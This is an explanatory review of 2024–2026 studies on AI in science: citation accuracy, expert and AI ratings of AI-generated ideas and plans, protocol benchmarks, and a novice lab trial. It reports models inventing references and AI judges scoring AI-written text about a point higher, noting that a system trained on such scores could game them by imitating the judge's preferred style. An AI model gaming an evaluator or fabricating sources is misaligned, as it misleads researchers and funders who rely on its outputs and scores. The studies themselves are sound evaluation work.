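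In July 2026 Hell and colleagues repeated one project, on a theory of the early universe, with ChatGPT Pro 5.5. Only 4 of the 44 papers it listed were among the expert's 14, the same number ChatGPT-4o had found a year earlier. The expert had gone back to foundational work in field theory, while both models' lists stayed close to the keywords of the question. It is not obvious that the expert's list was better. To find out, researchers would need to have two expert teams and an assistant review the same question independently, then have other experts grade the three reviews without knowing who wrote each.

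### Invented and faulty citations

Whether a cited paper exists can be checked objectively, and AI models have clearly improved on this measure. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early study in which Walters and Wilder checked 636 references in short reviews by two models. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. By mid-2025, Hell and colleagues found that 3% of 641 AI references were invented, but another 64% were real papers with at least one wrong detail, most often the first author. Deep Research invented none and got 22% of its references partly wrong. In the one project that ChatGPT Pro 5.5 repeated, all 40 of the references that Hell and colleagues checked were correct. They credit better search and checking tools as much as the model.

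How often a model invents sources now depends on the model and on how it gets its sources. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose references from a list of real papers. GPT-4.1 mini did worst, with 1.1% of its citations not on the list, compared with 0.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 and none for GPT-5. Newer models rarely invent sources even from memory, at least in one narrow field. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940 cited sections, while two small Nemotron models accounted for most of the invented laws. A country has far fewer statutes than the world has journal articles, so the same model may do worse in science.

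Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten systems from 2024 and 2025 and found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited had probably never existed. Google's research agent cited the most addresses and had the highest share of these. When the researchers gave three models a small program that tests links, the share of broken links fell below 1%.

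Many researchers evidently do not run such checks. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched databases of published work for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references always fail to match, so they took the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025, usually a few in an otherwise normal paper. When preprints with unmatched references were later published in journals, 85% of the invented references were still there.

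Counts of invented references need a baseline because the tools that detect them also make mistakes. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in a set of AI survey papers were invented. A second audit, which used the reference lists in the papers' source files, found about 0.14%.

These counts cover only whether a source exists and whether its details are right, so a real paper that does not support the sentence citing it would not count as an error in any of them. Somebody has to read the paper to find that kind of error, such as an effect size that is not in it, whereas a program can find a dead link in a second.

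## Expert ratings of AI-written ideas and research plans

Nobody can check an idea for a study until somebody has carried it out, so most researchers who evaluate AI-written ideas ask experts to rate them. In the best-known study, from 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University collected ideas from 49 specialists in natural language processing (the branch of computing that deals with human language) and from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers who did not know which ideas were AI-written rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones but somewhat less feasible. That model is long out of date, and the study left open whether ideas that impress reviewers lead to good research.

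### What happened when researchers carried the ideas out

To find out, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the earlier study. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics, with no sign of who had written it. AI had written 24 of the ideas and people 19. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments but not the method itself. Then 58 other specialists, who also did not know where the ideas came from, reviewed the papers and code. Each project received four or five reviews. The table gives the average scores, out of ten, before and after the work.

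| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas started ahead of the human ideas on every scale and finished behind on every scale. The evidence that the AI ideas fell further is stronger than the evidence that they ended up worse. On effectiveness, AI ideas lost 1.88 points and human ideas lost 0.05, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.003). The final lead of the human ideas is statistically significant on most scales if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation, but reviews of the same project are not independent. When Si and colleagues averaged the reviews so that each idea counted once, none of the final differences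 was significant.

The reviewers' comments explain much of the fall. Before the experiments, reviewers tended to assume that a method would work, and one called an AI idea exciting enough to publish if the results showed a significant improvement. Afterwards they could see that a method hardly beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run, or had not been tested against a strong competitor. Some AI ideas also could not be carried out in full in three months. Six of them called for human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers had to use an AI judge instead. In at least one case, the reviewers had praised the planned human study. None of the human ideas needed this change. Leaving out the six ideas did not alter the main result, so poor planning explains only a small part of it.

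The researchers logged every change they made, which gives some evidence on whether AI ideas lack methodological detail. They made about three changes per idea, whether a human or an AI had written it. They filled in or altered the wording of prompts 13 times for the 19 human ideas, but only 7 times for the 24 AI ideas. They changed the proposed dataset 18 times for the AI ideas and 11 times for the human ones, and the measure of success 13 times against 5. The counts are small, but they suggest that the AI ideas gave more detail and that more of it was unsuitable. Si and colleagues had to drop one further project because the idea was too vague to carry out unless the researcher invented the method.

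All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, which limits how far the result applies to other sciences. Researchers working on AI ideas spent less time on them than those working on human ideas (94 hours against 113), although reviewers found both sets equally faithful to the original idea. Scores before the work were only weakly related to scores after it, and the AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. The most general lesson may be that an expert's opinion of an untried idea is poor evidence of how the research will turn out, even when the expert does not know whether a person or an AI proposed it.

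### Hypotheses for scientists' own papers

One way to get better opinions is to ask people about the subject they know best. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, started from 121,640 preprints, which are papers that scientists post before peer review. Most were in biology and medicine, with smaller numbers in social science and chemistry. An AI model extracted the question that each paper set out to answer and the background to it, and a filter discarded cases in which this text gave away the authors' own hypothesis. Then 26 models proposed hypotheses of their own. Bao and colleagues invited 112,101 authors to rate the results. About 6% took part, or 6,749 people, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Each author rated five hypotheses on four scales from 1 to 9:

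- **Novelty:** how much the hypothesis adds to the question and background that the model received.
- **Feasibility:** whether somebody could design a concrete experiment to test it.
- **Probability:** how likely it is to be true, before any test.
- **Willingness to pursue:** whether the author would take it up in a future paper.

Average ratings were near the middle of the scales in every field. They do not show whether the AI hypotheses were better or worse than human ones, because the scientists did not rate their own hypotheses in the same way and knew that the others came from AI. The ratings are more useful for showing how scientists choose which hypotheses to pursue. When the same scientist rated one hypothesis a point more probable than another, their willingness to pursue it was 0.31 points higher, other things being equal. The increase was 0.13 for a point of feasibility and only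 0.12 for a point of novelty, the quality for which AI ideas became known in 2024. Scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated these as less novel.

Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to pursue the AI hypotheses, although they rated the hypotheses as no less novel, feasible or probable. The difference is small, about 0.16 points between the least and most cited people in a field. It could reflect distrust of AI, since all the raters knew the hypotheses were AI-generated, but busy senior researchers may also have less time for anyone else's ideas.

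Social scientists gave the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability, though the differences between fields were small. Bao and colleagues suspect this is because social scientists often hold competing theories of the same thing, so a model has no settled line of reasoning to reproduce. They found some evidence against two other explanations. A sample of typical training text covered the vocabulary of the social science questions better than that of biology or chemistry, so a lack of training text is probably not the cause. If the models had only repeated common sense about human behaviour, social scientists should have rated the hypotheses as obvious but probably true, and they did not. The survey could not rule out that social scientists are simply harsher raters.

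#### Predictions that nothing will happen

The paper's title refers partly to null hypotheses. Bao and colleagues counted only nulls that the researcher expects to be true, which are rarer than the formal null hypotheses that every statistical test has and researchers usually hope to reject. In one of their examples, the question was how the political mix of people's social media feeds over six months affects their feelings about the opposing party. The human authors predicted no change because they believed dislike of the other party comes from stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that more content from the other side would reduce hostility. The reasoning model o3 predicted that it would reduce hostility among weak partisans and increase it among strong ones.

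Human authors proposed such a null in 0.8% of the papers, and nearly every model did so in less than 0.4%. When the authors had proposed one, all the models missed it in 90.6% of cases. The gap remained when the models received the paper's full introduction, when they could search the web, and when the questions came from journal articles published in 2026 with no earlier preprint.

The difference is consistent, but its practical size is unclear because people rarely predict no effect either. The comparison also puts the models at a slight disadvantage, since authors may have predicted no effect after a pilot study found none, and the models had no access to that data. Still, the result fits the argument that models learn from a literature that leaves out failures.

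Another possible explanation is training on human preferences, because raters may prefer a confident positive claim to a prediction of no effect. Bao and colleagues partly tested this by comparing three small open models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. After training, Qwen3-4B proposed 71% fewer predictions of no effect and Ministral-3B 91% fewer, but OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more. The comparison doesn't settle the question, because that training includes more than human preferences and the results from the three small models were mixed.

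The published literature may be moving in the same direction. In medicine and social science, the share of abstracts with no null statement fell until 2022 and has risen since the release of ChatGPT. Bao and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the rise. They tested one way it could have, by having Claude Opus 5.5 polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019, and the polishing did not change the rate of null statements.

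#### Do models all have the same ideas?

Bisht and colleagues' finding that 12 leading models converged on similar hypotheses now looks less general. Bao and colleagues compared hypotheses using embeddings, lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar meanings. The 19 models that answered without first writing out their reasoning produced very similar hypotheses. The seven reasoning models' hypotheses varied more, and their spread did not differ significantly from that of the human authors' hypotheses. Models from the same company were no more alike than models from different companies, which suggests that similar training matters more than which company does it. All 26 models date from 2025 or earlier.

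The comparison with people is limited because each paper had only one set of authors. Bao and colleagues could measure how much human hypotheses varied across papers, but not how much 20 scientists would have disagreed about the same question.

### Research plans in physics and astronomy

In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) compared research plans written by people and by AI for the eight projects that Hell and colleagues had used to test literature searches. An expert wrote a title, background and goal for each project. A graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who worked on the topic then wrote a one-page plan without AI. Between June and September 2025, students from outside the topic gave the same information to ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 and kept each model's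 first answer. The resulting 32 plans, eight by people and 24 by AI, all had the same headings, at most five steps and fewer than 300 words of method.

Four faculty members and senior postdoctoral researchers, all co-authors of the study, scored the plans without knowing who had written them. Two much newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, did the same in mid-2026. The rubric gave one to five points each for clear structure, suitable methods, planning of resources and tools, and a realistic timeline that allowed for risks. The average scores were as follows.

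| Author of the plan | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 3.25 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.52 | 4.25 | 4.16 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.74 | 4.53 | 4.41 |
| Human researcher | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |

The human reviewers rated the AI and human plans about equally overall, with averages of 3.51 and 3.52. They preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, but one human plan, on the surroundings of merging black holes, scored only 2.4 and lowered the human average. They scored the human plans higher for suitable methods (3.72 against 3.46) and the AI plans higher for planning resources and tools. The AI plans did worst on timeline and risk.

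Liu and colleagues also report that the AI plans' advantage was greatest where the human plan was weakest, with a correlation of −0.95 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship). This is less informative than it looks because the advantage is the AI score minus the human score, so the human score is part of both quantities being compared. If the AI plans had earned the same score in every project, the correlation would have been −1.

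The reviewers also guessed whether a human or an AI had written each plan. The human reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, with individual accuracy ranging from 59% to 88%. The paper's abstract lists human accuracy as 100%, but in its results only AI reviewers reached that figure. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 got every plan right, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified only 67% of the AI plans.

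Both kinds of reviewer relied on similar clues. AI plans tended to have five tidy phases, timelines in round numbers of months, long lists of tools and no citations. They named large sky surveys without explaining the choice, added a standard sentence about risk, and promised products such as a "public white paper". Human plans cited particular papers by author and year and used laboratory slang such as "donuts". They gave specific values, such as 0.2 galaxies of a certain type per square arcminute or a range of energies for a laser pulse, and included cautious steps such as testing a method on simulations before real data. The human reviewers did not apply these clues consistently, and one guessed that a plan was AI-written because they had "already selected two humans".

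Several of these clues are differences in methodological detail. Since every plan had the same word limit, the human planners evidently used some of their words for numbers where the models listed tools. Yet the reviewers did not score the AI plans lower overall, possibly because the rubric rewards a clear structure and a full list of resources but has no criterion for whether a competent person could follow the plan. The AI plans could therefore still leave more for the researcher to settle, despite the equal scores.

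The result also applies only to the default answers of mid-2025 models. The models received just a title and two paragraphs, with no request for parameter values and no chance to revise, while each human planner worked on the topic every day. The study had eight projects, and its reviewers often disagreed, so it could not have detected a small difference in quality in either direction.

### Theories tested against data

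Carrying out a research idea takes months, but some predictions can be checked against data immediately. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, September 2026) compared 25 model setups with 13 professors and 60 doctoral students. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were much newer than those in the other studies. The models and people had to explain which academic papers discuss racial or gender inequality in their titles or abstracts. All received the same 13 features of a paper, such as its discipline, the number of authors and the estimated share of women among them. Each picked five features as the best predictors and three pairs of features as having the most important combined effects, predicted the direction of each effect, and wrote a theory to explain the choices.

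Li and colleagues then compared the choices with the strongest patterns that machine-learning programs had found in tens of thousands of papers. They scored the match with a measure called cosine similarity. Because every theorist chose five features and the data also supplied five, this reduces to

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{5}$$

where "right" counts the chosen features that were among the best five and had the correct direction, and "wrong" counts those that were among the best five but had the opposite direction. Somebody who found three of the five and got one direction wrong would score (2 − 1)/5 = 0.2. For pairs the divisor is three, and random guessing averages zero in both cases. Li and colleagues also pooled the answers of each group into one joint prediction.

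| Prediction | Average person | Average model | 73 people pooled | 25 models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, pairs | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender, pairs | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

The average model did at least as well as the average person on every task except the one where both did no better than guessing, and it did much better on pairs of features for race. People gained more from pooling because their mistakes were more varied. Measured with embeddings, their written theories were also about 2.4 times as far from their group's average as the models' theories were from theirs. This need not contradict the wide range that Bao and colleagues found in reasoning models, because the two studies measured different things. One model's hypotheses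 may vary as much from paper to paper as people's do, while 25 models given the same question still produce much the same answer. Li and colleagues' measure is more relevant to a group of scientists who all consult AI about one problem.

The models and people also missed some of the same things. Only 18 of the 98 contributors realised that the share of women among a paper's authors would help predict whether it discussed race, although this was one of the strongest predictors.

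#### Complexity that raises ratings but not accuracy

The models' theories were more than twice as long as the human ones. They typically had about seven causal paths and five unobserved variables, compared with five paths and two variables in the human theories. Two professors rated samples of the theories for clarity, causal reasoning, depth, creativity and persuasiveness, without knowing who had written each one. Both the professors and GPT-5.5 gave the AI theories higher marks. GPT-5.5 gave higher marks to theories with more causal paths and more words, but those theories did not predict the data any better. Li and colleagues call the extra complexity partly "ornamental". It may still have been useful, since a theory can be valuable without predicting correlations, but this is a second case in which ratings of the text were a poor guide to how well the idea performed.

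The theorists then saw the results and could revise their theories, which was a fairly direct test of whether models respond to contrary evidence. The models rewrote their theories about 42% more than the people did on the embedding measure. People with worse predictions made bigger changes, but the amount the models rewrote had almost no relation to how wrong they had been. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may have written a fresh answer to a longer prompt instead of correcting an earlier belief. The embedding measure records changes in meaning, not improvements, so it cannot show which group ended up with the better theories.

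Only 17 of the 73 human scientists were specialists who had published on racial or gender inequality, and many of the doctoral students worked in fields such as operations management and computing. The participants spent a median of a little over two hours. The specialists did better than the non-specialists on pairs of features for gender (0.118 against −0.042), the task at which everybody else failed, but that is one result out of four. The study covers a single topic, and the possible explanations were supplied in advance. Li and colleagues propose teams of several people and one strong model, but they did not test this.

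### When an AI model is the judge

Expert ratings are slow and expensive, so many studies use AI judges instead. Bao and colleagues compared three AI judges with the scientists in their survey. The correlation between a judge and the experts never exceeded 0.35 on any scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The judges gave nearly every hypothesis a score in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ones low scores. Telling the judges to use extreme scores hardly helped. When the judges picked which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher, they were right 53% to 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and rewording the question without changing its meaning changed their choices. These were 2025 models, and newer judges may do better.

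A judge that favours one side is a greater danger to a study than a noisy one, which only adds uncertainty. In the physics study, the AI and human reviewers gave the human plans almost the same scores, but the AI reviewers scored the AI plans about a point higher than the human reviewers did. The preference remained when the AI reviewer scored the plans before guessing who had written them. It also did not depend on which company made the reviewer, since Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 both gave their highest average to the plans by ChatGPT. In Bao and colleagues' test of novelty, DeepSeek R1 gave the AI hypotheses 7.30 and the human authors' own 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI hypotheses 6.67 and the human ones 4.36.

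A simple model shows what this does to an evaluation. Suppose that the judge's score is the quality of the text, Q, plus a bonus b for writing that reads like AI. The measured lead of AI over people is then

$$\text{measured lead} = (Q_{\text{AI}} - Q_{\text{human}}) + b$$

If the human reviewers' scores in the physics study are taken as the measure of quality, the true lead of the AI-written plans is 3.51 − 3.52 = −0.01. Claude Opus 4.8 gave them a lead of 4.47 − 3.59 = 0.88, so its bonus for AI-written plans was about 0.89. A larger study would reduce the random error but not this bonus, so with 3,000 plans the same judge would still give the AI-written ones a lead of nearly a point. A funder that ranked applications by its scores would favour applicants who had let AI write their plans. The US National Institutes of Health already forbids its reviewers to use generative AI for their critiques.

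The bonus did not cancel out here, even though the study compared only AI systems with each other. The human reviewers ranked DeepSeek's plans first and ChatGPT's last, while both AI reviewers ranked ChatGPT's first and Claude's last. The differences are small and there were only eight projects, but they suggest that the bonus varies between models. If it does, no fixed correction can remove it.

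The harm grows if developers also use the judge's scores to choose or train their systems, since a system can then raise its score by writing in the style the judge scores highly. *HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) tested whether an AI judge's ratings of research ideas predict anything about later research. Llama 3.3 wrote 200 ideas on AI topics, half after looking up papers from before June 2023 and half from the name of the topic alone. A program then searched 27,589 papers from the following 30 months for close matches, and scored each idea by how often its best match had been cited and whether it had appeared at a leading conference. Of the ideas that drew on papers, 81% had a match, compared with 42% of the others, and their average score from the program was 2.5 times as high. The AI judge, Qwen3-32B, rated the two groups almost the same, 7.44 and 7.40 out of ten, and rated the ideas from the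 topic name alone as more novel. Many of the ideas it overrated were broad proposals for "holistic frameworks" that matched no paper.

Jiang's measure is biased against truly original ideas, which will also fail to match what other people went on to publish. The model's training text ran to December 2023, six months into the period that supplied the matching papers, so it may have included some of them. But this possible overlap applies to both groups of ideas, so it does not explain why the judge could not tell them apart.

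Checking the judge against human experts on a sample can also mislead. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 and the professors agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.82. Part of that agreement probably comes from mixing AI and human theories in one sample. Two raters who both prefer one group will agree about most pairs with one theory from each group, even if they disagree within each group. The professors also shared the judge's high opinion of AI theories whose extra complexity did not make them more accurate. A sounder check would measure agreement separately for human and AI texts, and compare the ratings with an outcome that is not an opinion.

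AI judges are more reliable when they have something to compare an answer with, as in SciConBench, where the judge was about as reliable as a doctor. For open-ended ideas, Bao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on their scientists' ratings. In biology, its picks of the more novel of two hypotheses matched the scientists' 69% of the time. Conference reviewers agree with each other about 61% of the time on which of two papers is better, though that is a different task. The trained judge is clearly better at predicting what scientists will like. But it has learned their current tastes, and Si and colleagues found that how much experts like an untested idea predicts little about the experiment's outcome.

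## Tests of laboratory protocols and bench work

Protocols allow firmer tests than untried ideas, whose outcomes experts have to guess. A grader can compare a protocol with a procedure that already works, and somebody can follow it at the bench. Missing methodological detail is also most harmful in protocols. Almost all protocol tests come from biology, where public collections hold more than 20,000 written protocols.

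### How graders mark a protocol

Changing the medium, the liquid that feeds cells growing in a dish, is one of the simplest jobs in a cell laboratory and has to be done every two or three days. Even so, a written answer on how to do it can fall short in at least six ways, which cover most of what graders look for.

| What graders check | How an answer about changing medium can fail |
|---|---|
| Steps | The dish never goes back into the incubator. |
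| Order | The fresh medium goes in before the old medium comes out. |
| Quantities | "Add fresh medium", with no volume. A dish 10 cm across usually takes about 10 mL. |
| Conditions | No temperature or carbon dioxide level for the incubator. |
| Consistency | The first step prepares medium for six dishes and the last one treats eight. |
| Fit to the laboratory | A step needs a 25 mL pipette in a laboratory whose largest holds 10 mL. |

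In *BioMARS*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested several models on a cell-culture question while building a robotic cell laboratory controlled by language models. They scored answers from 1 for a wrong procedure to 5 for a fully detailed and accurate one, and counted anything below 3 as a failure. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 1 because it advised throwing away healthy dishes and starting again. DeepSeek-R1 scored 2 because it suggested detaching the cells and spreading them over new dishes, which is a different procedure. When the researchers added a checker for the logic of the steps, DeepSeek-R1 correctly described rinsing the cells and replacing the medium but left out the temperature and carbon dioxide level, and scored 4. With a second checker for the biology, the answer included exact volumes, 37 °C and 5% carbon dioxide, and scored 5.

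Whether a 4 is the right mark depends on the reader. An experienced cell biologist would hardly notice that the incubator settings are missing, since 37 °C and 5% carbon dioxide are usual for human cells, but a newcomer with an unfamiliar incubator could kill the cells.

The test had 70 questions, covering ten procedures for each of seven kinds of cell. GPT-4o, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-R1 all averaged 3 or less without the checkers, while DeepSeek-R1 with both checkers consistently scored 5. The models are old, but the same model failed or passed depending on whether it had the checkers, so a poor first answer was weak evidence of what the model could provide.

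### The benchmarks of 2025

BioProBench, a 2025 benchmark of biological protocols, includes tasks such as recognising errors and putting steps in order. These are easy to mark, but a model can sort shuffled steps correctly without knowing any of the volumes or temperatures. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) raises the related objection that a scientist with a faulty protocol has to find and repair the fault without a list of options.

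Marking a whole protocol automatically is hard because two good protocols for the same job can use different words. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-Experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-Based Reward Mechanism* with SciRecipe, a dataset of about 12,000 protocols from 27 areas of biology. They had a model write each step twice, once as an ordinary sentence and once as a record with three parts: an action, the objects it applies to, and parameters such as temperature or time. A program can then compare these records with those of a reference protocol.

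The program first compares the number of steps. If the reference has ten steps, an answer with twelve gets 0.87 for length and one with sixteen gets nothing. It then multiplies this by a score for content, which is

$$r = \text{Order} + \operatorname{average}\big[\,m\,(\text{Obj} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Par})\,\big]$$

Order is 1 if the actions come in the right sequence, allowing for extra or missing ones, and 0 otherwise. The average covers the steps whose actions match the reference. Obj is the overlap between the two lists of objects, from 0 to 1, and Par is the overlap between the parameters. The factor m lowers the credit for a step that appears far from its proper place.

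A perfect answer scores 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. An answer with every action and object in the right order but no quantities or conditions scores 1 + 1 = 2, or 80% of the maximum, even if every reference step includes some. Sun and colleagues chose this leniency deliberately, arguing that researchers also forgive small errors of detail when the logic of an experiment is sound. A high score is therefore good evidence about steps and their order, but much weaker evidence about methodological detail.

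Sun and colleagues also trained a model called Thoth, using the score as its reward. Thoth beat both commercial and open models on step alignment, order and content. The other models often produced steps that were redundant, out of order or invented. Part of Thoth's lead may come from being trained on the same measure used to grade it, unlike the other models.

### Changes that scientists really made

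Scientists usually start from a published protocol and have to adapt it to a different sample, instrument or budget without disrupting a later step. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from such adaptations. The team works at Benchling, which makes software for writing and storing laboratory protocols. They compared published protocols with versions that scientists had changed on the platform, and produced 149 tasks from 96 protocols. At least two scientists, each with a doctorate and three or more years of experience, reviewed every task.

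Each model received the published protocol and a question in a scientist's everyday words. It could search the web and had to answer in one reply. An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, then gave each criterion in the rubric 0, 1 or 2 marks. If criterion i has weight wᵢ and receives sᵢ marks, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{2\sum_i w_i}$$

An answer that earns 2, 1 and 0 marks on criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2 scores 13/20, or 65%.

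Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 59.2%. The other eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3, scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Every model had the source protocol, so a failure to find the right document cannot explain the lost marks.

It is hard to judge AI from these scores. Sivakumar and colleagues chose difficult tasks and did not have human experts attempt them, so a good scientist might also score well below 100%. The models could not ask about the laboratory's stock or equipment, as a colleague would. The test also covers more than methodological detail. Only 14 of the 149 tasks are mainly about specifying or adapting a procedure, while 38 require the model to check a plan, 35 to interpret a measurement and 29 to find out what went wrong.

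Each model answered every question ten times, and Sivakumar and colleagues calculated the score a user would get by always picking the best of the ten answers. For Claude Opus 5 this was about 75%, so the model could often supply a point that its typical answer left out. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol were level on a single attempt, but Kimi K3 was clearly ahead over ten because its answers varied more. To get these scores, however, a user has to know which answer is best, and anyone able to tell may not have needed the help.

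From an informal reading of the failures, Sivakumar and colleagues report that models did relatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence. The models did worse at judging which of several acceptable approaches an expert would think best, which fits the idea that published text lacks tacit knowledge. Deciding which experiment to run next also depends on such judgement, and in September 2026 the best agents met only about 41% of the criteria for it in *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026).

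### How much a source protocol helps

An AI system that searches for a protocol may still leave its details out of the answer. *BioMARS 2.0* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems that retrieve published sources. FlashRAG, a general tool, finds relevant passages and passes them to the model. The paper's own system first picks a main source and sorts its contents into operations, materials, recipes, timing and troubleshooting. It then draws up a plan that links each step to the source, writes the protocol from the plan, and checks the result against fixed rules.

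The new system and FlashRAG each ran on 47 tasks with four models, producing 376 protocols. Experts reviewed the scores, which covered five qualities. The new system's average score was higher than FlashRAG's by 14.5% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, 17.5% with GPT-4o, 17.8% with Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 20.9% with Qwen 3.6 Flash. Depending on the model, the score for procedural detail rose by 2.9 to 4.2 points out of 10, and the score for accurate content rose by 6.7 to 11.3 points out of 30. In one task about growing retinal tissue, the new system's protocol gave the oxygen level for each period and a schedule for changing the medium, while FlashRAG's protocol, written by the same model, specified neither.

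A gain of three or four points out of ten is large, given that the model stayed the same. Much of the missing detail was evidently in the literature but didn't make it into the simpler system's output. Both systems used retrieval, so the comparison doesn't show how much retrieval itself adds.

The system also has to turn protocols into commands for a robot, which needs details that a person can do without. A person who reads "Medium is changed every other day" knows how much to use. BioMARS 2.0 turned that sentence into commands to remove the old medium, add new medium from a particular bottle and return the same dish to the incubator. It left the volume blank because the source did not give one, which is better than guessing because somebody can see the blank and fill it in. Across 119 steps, the commands scored an average of 86 out of 100 for matching the source's requirements with Qwen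 3.6 Flash, and 84 with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

### Finding the faulty step

A user who cannot judge a protocol might ask another model to check it. Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *BioPRM*, tested this on 2,649 short protocols with 11,701 steps. Some steps contained one of four types of planted error: an unsuitable action, the wrong material, an invalid condition, or reliance on something not yet done. The researchers also trained their own checker, BioPRM, from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that had already been trained to write protocols.

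| Model | Faulty steps it found | Flagged steps that were faulty | F1 for steps | Sound protocols it called faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioPRM | 70% | 85% | 77% | 9% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 51% | 67% | 58% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 57% | 41% | 48% | 43% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 54% | 45% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56% | 36% | 43% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 59% | 26% | 36% | 35% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 42% | 24% | 30% | 16% |
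| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 24% | 15% | 5% |

Shao and colleagues also report accuracy, which is high for every model but not very informative. The scores imply that only about one step in ten was faulty, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right about 90% of the time. GPT-6 Luna judged 88% of the steps correctly. The false alarms in the last column matter more to a user. Claude Sonnet 5 raised one on half of the sound protocols, and a scientist would waste a lot of time following them all up.

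Specialised training raised a small model's F1 from 15% to 77%, well ahead of the much newer general models Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna, though neither was its company's strongest. The lead may be smaller on real drafts, because BioPRM learned from planted errors made in the same way as those in the test. A planted error usually alters a complete protocol, whereas a real draft may lack a detail that nobody ever supplied.

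Li and colleagues tried to cover both cases. They took sound protocols and made 500 faulty versions of each of four kinds:

- a wrong value, such as incubation at 4 °C instead of 37 °C
- a missing step that a later one depends on
- a mismatch between steps, such as samples for one number of tubes and reagents for another
- a vague instruction, such as "add an appropriate amount of buffer" where the original gave 500 µL

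They then added errors from protocols written by student teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. Their system, LabCompiler, diagnoses and repairs a protocol before preparing machine instructions, and it corrected errors better than leading general models. When the evidence does not show what a vague instruction meant, LabCompiler leaves the question for a person. This is right for the fourth kind of fault, because inventing a plausible volume would hide the gap.

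### Novices at the bench

Written tests cannot show whether an experiment would work. The best test of that so far is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They worried that AI might help untrained people do laboratory work with both good and harmful uses. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants.

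The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The models initially included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was added in August. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week. For each of the five tasks, they were given only a goal, with no protocol, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

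The main measure, fixed in advance, was success in all three of the core tasks.

| Share who succeeded | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| The easiest core task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| The same task, among those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

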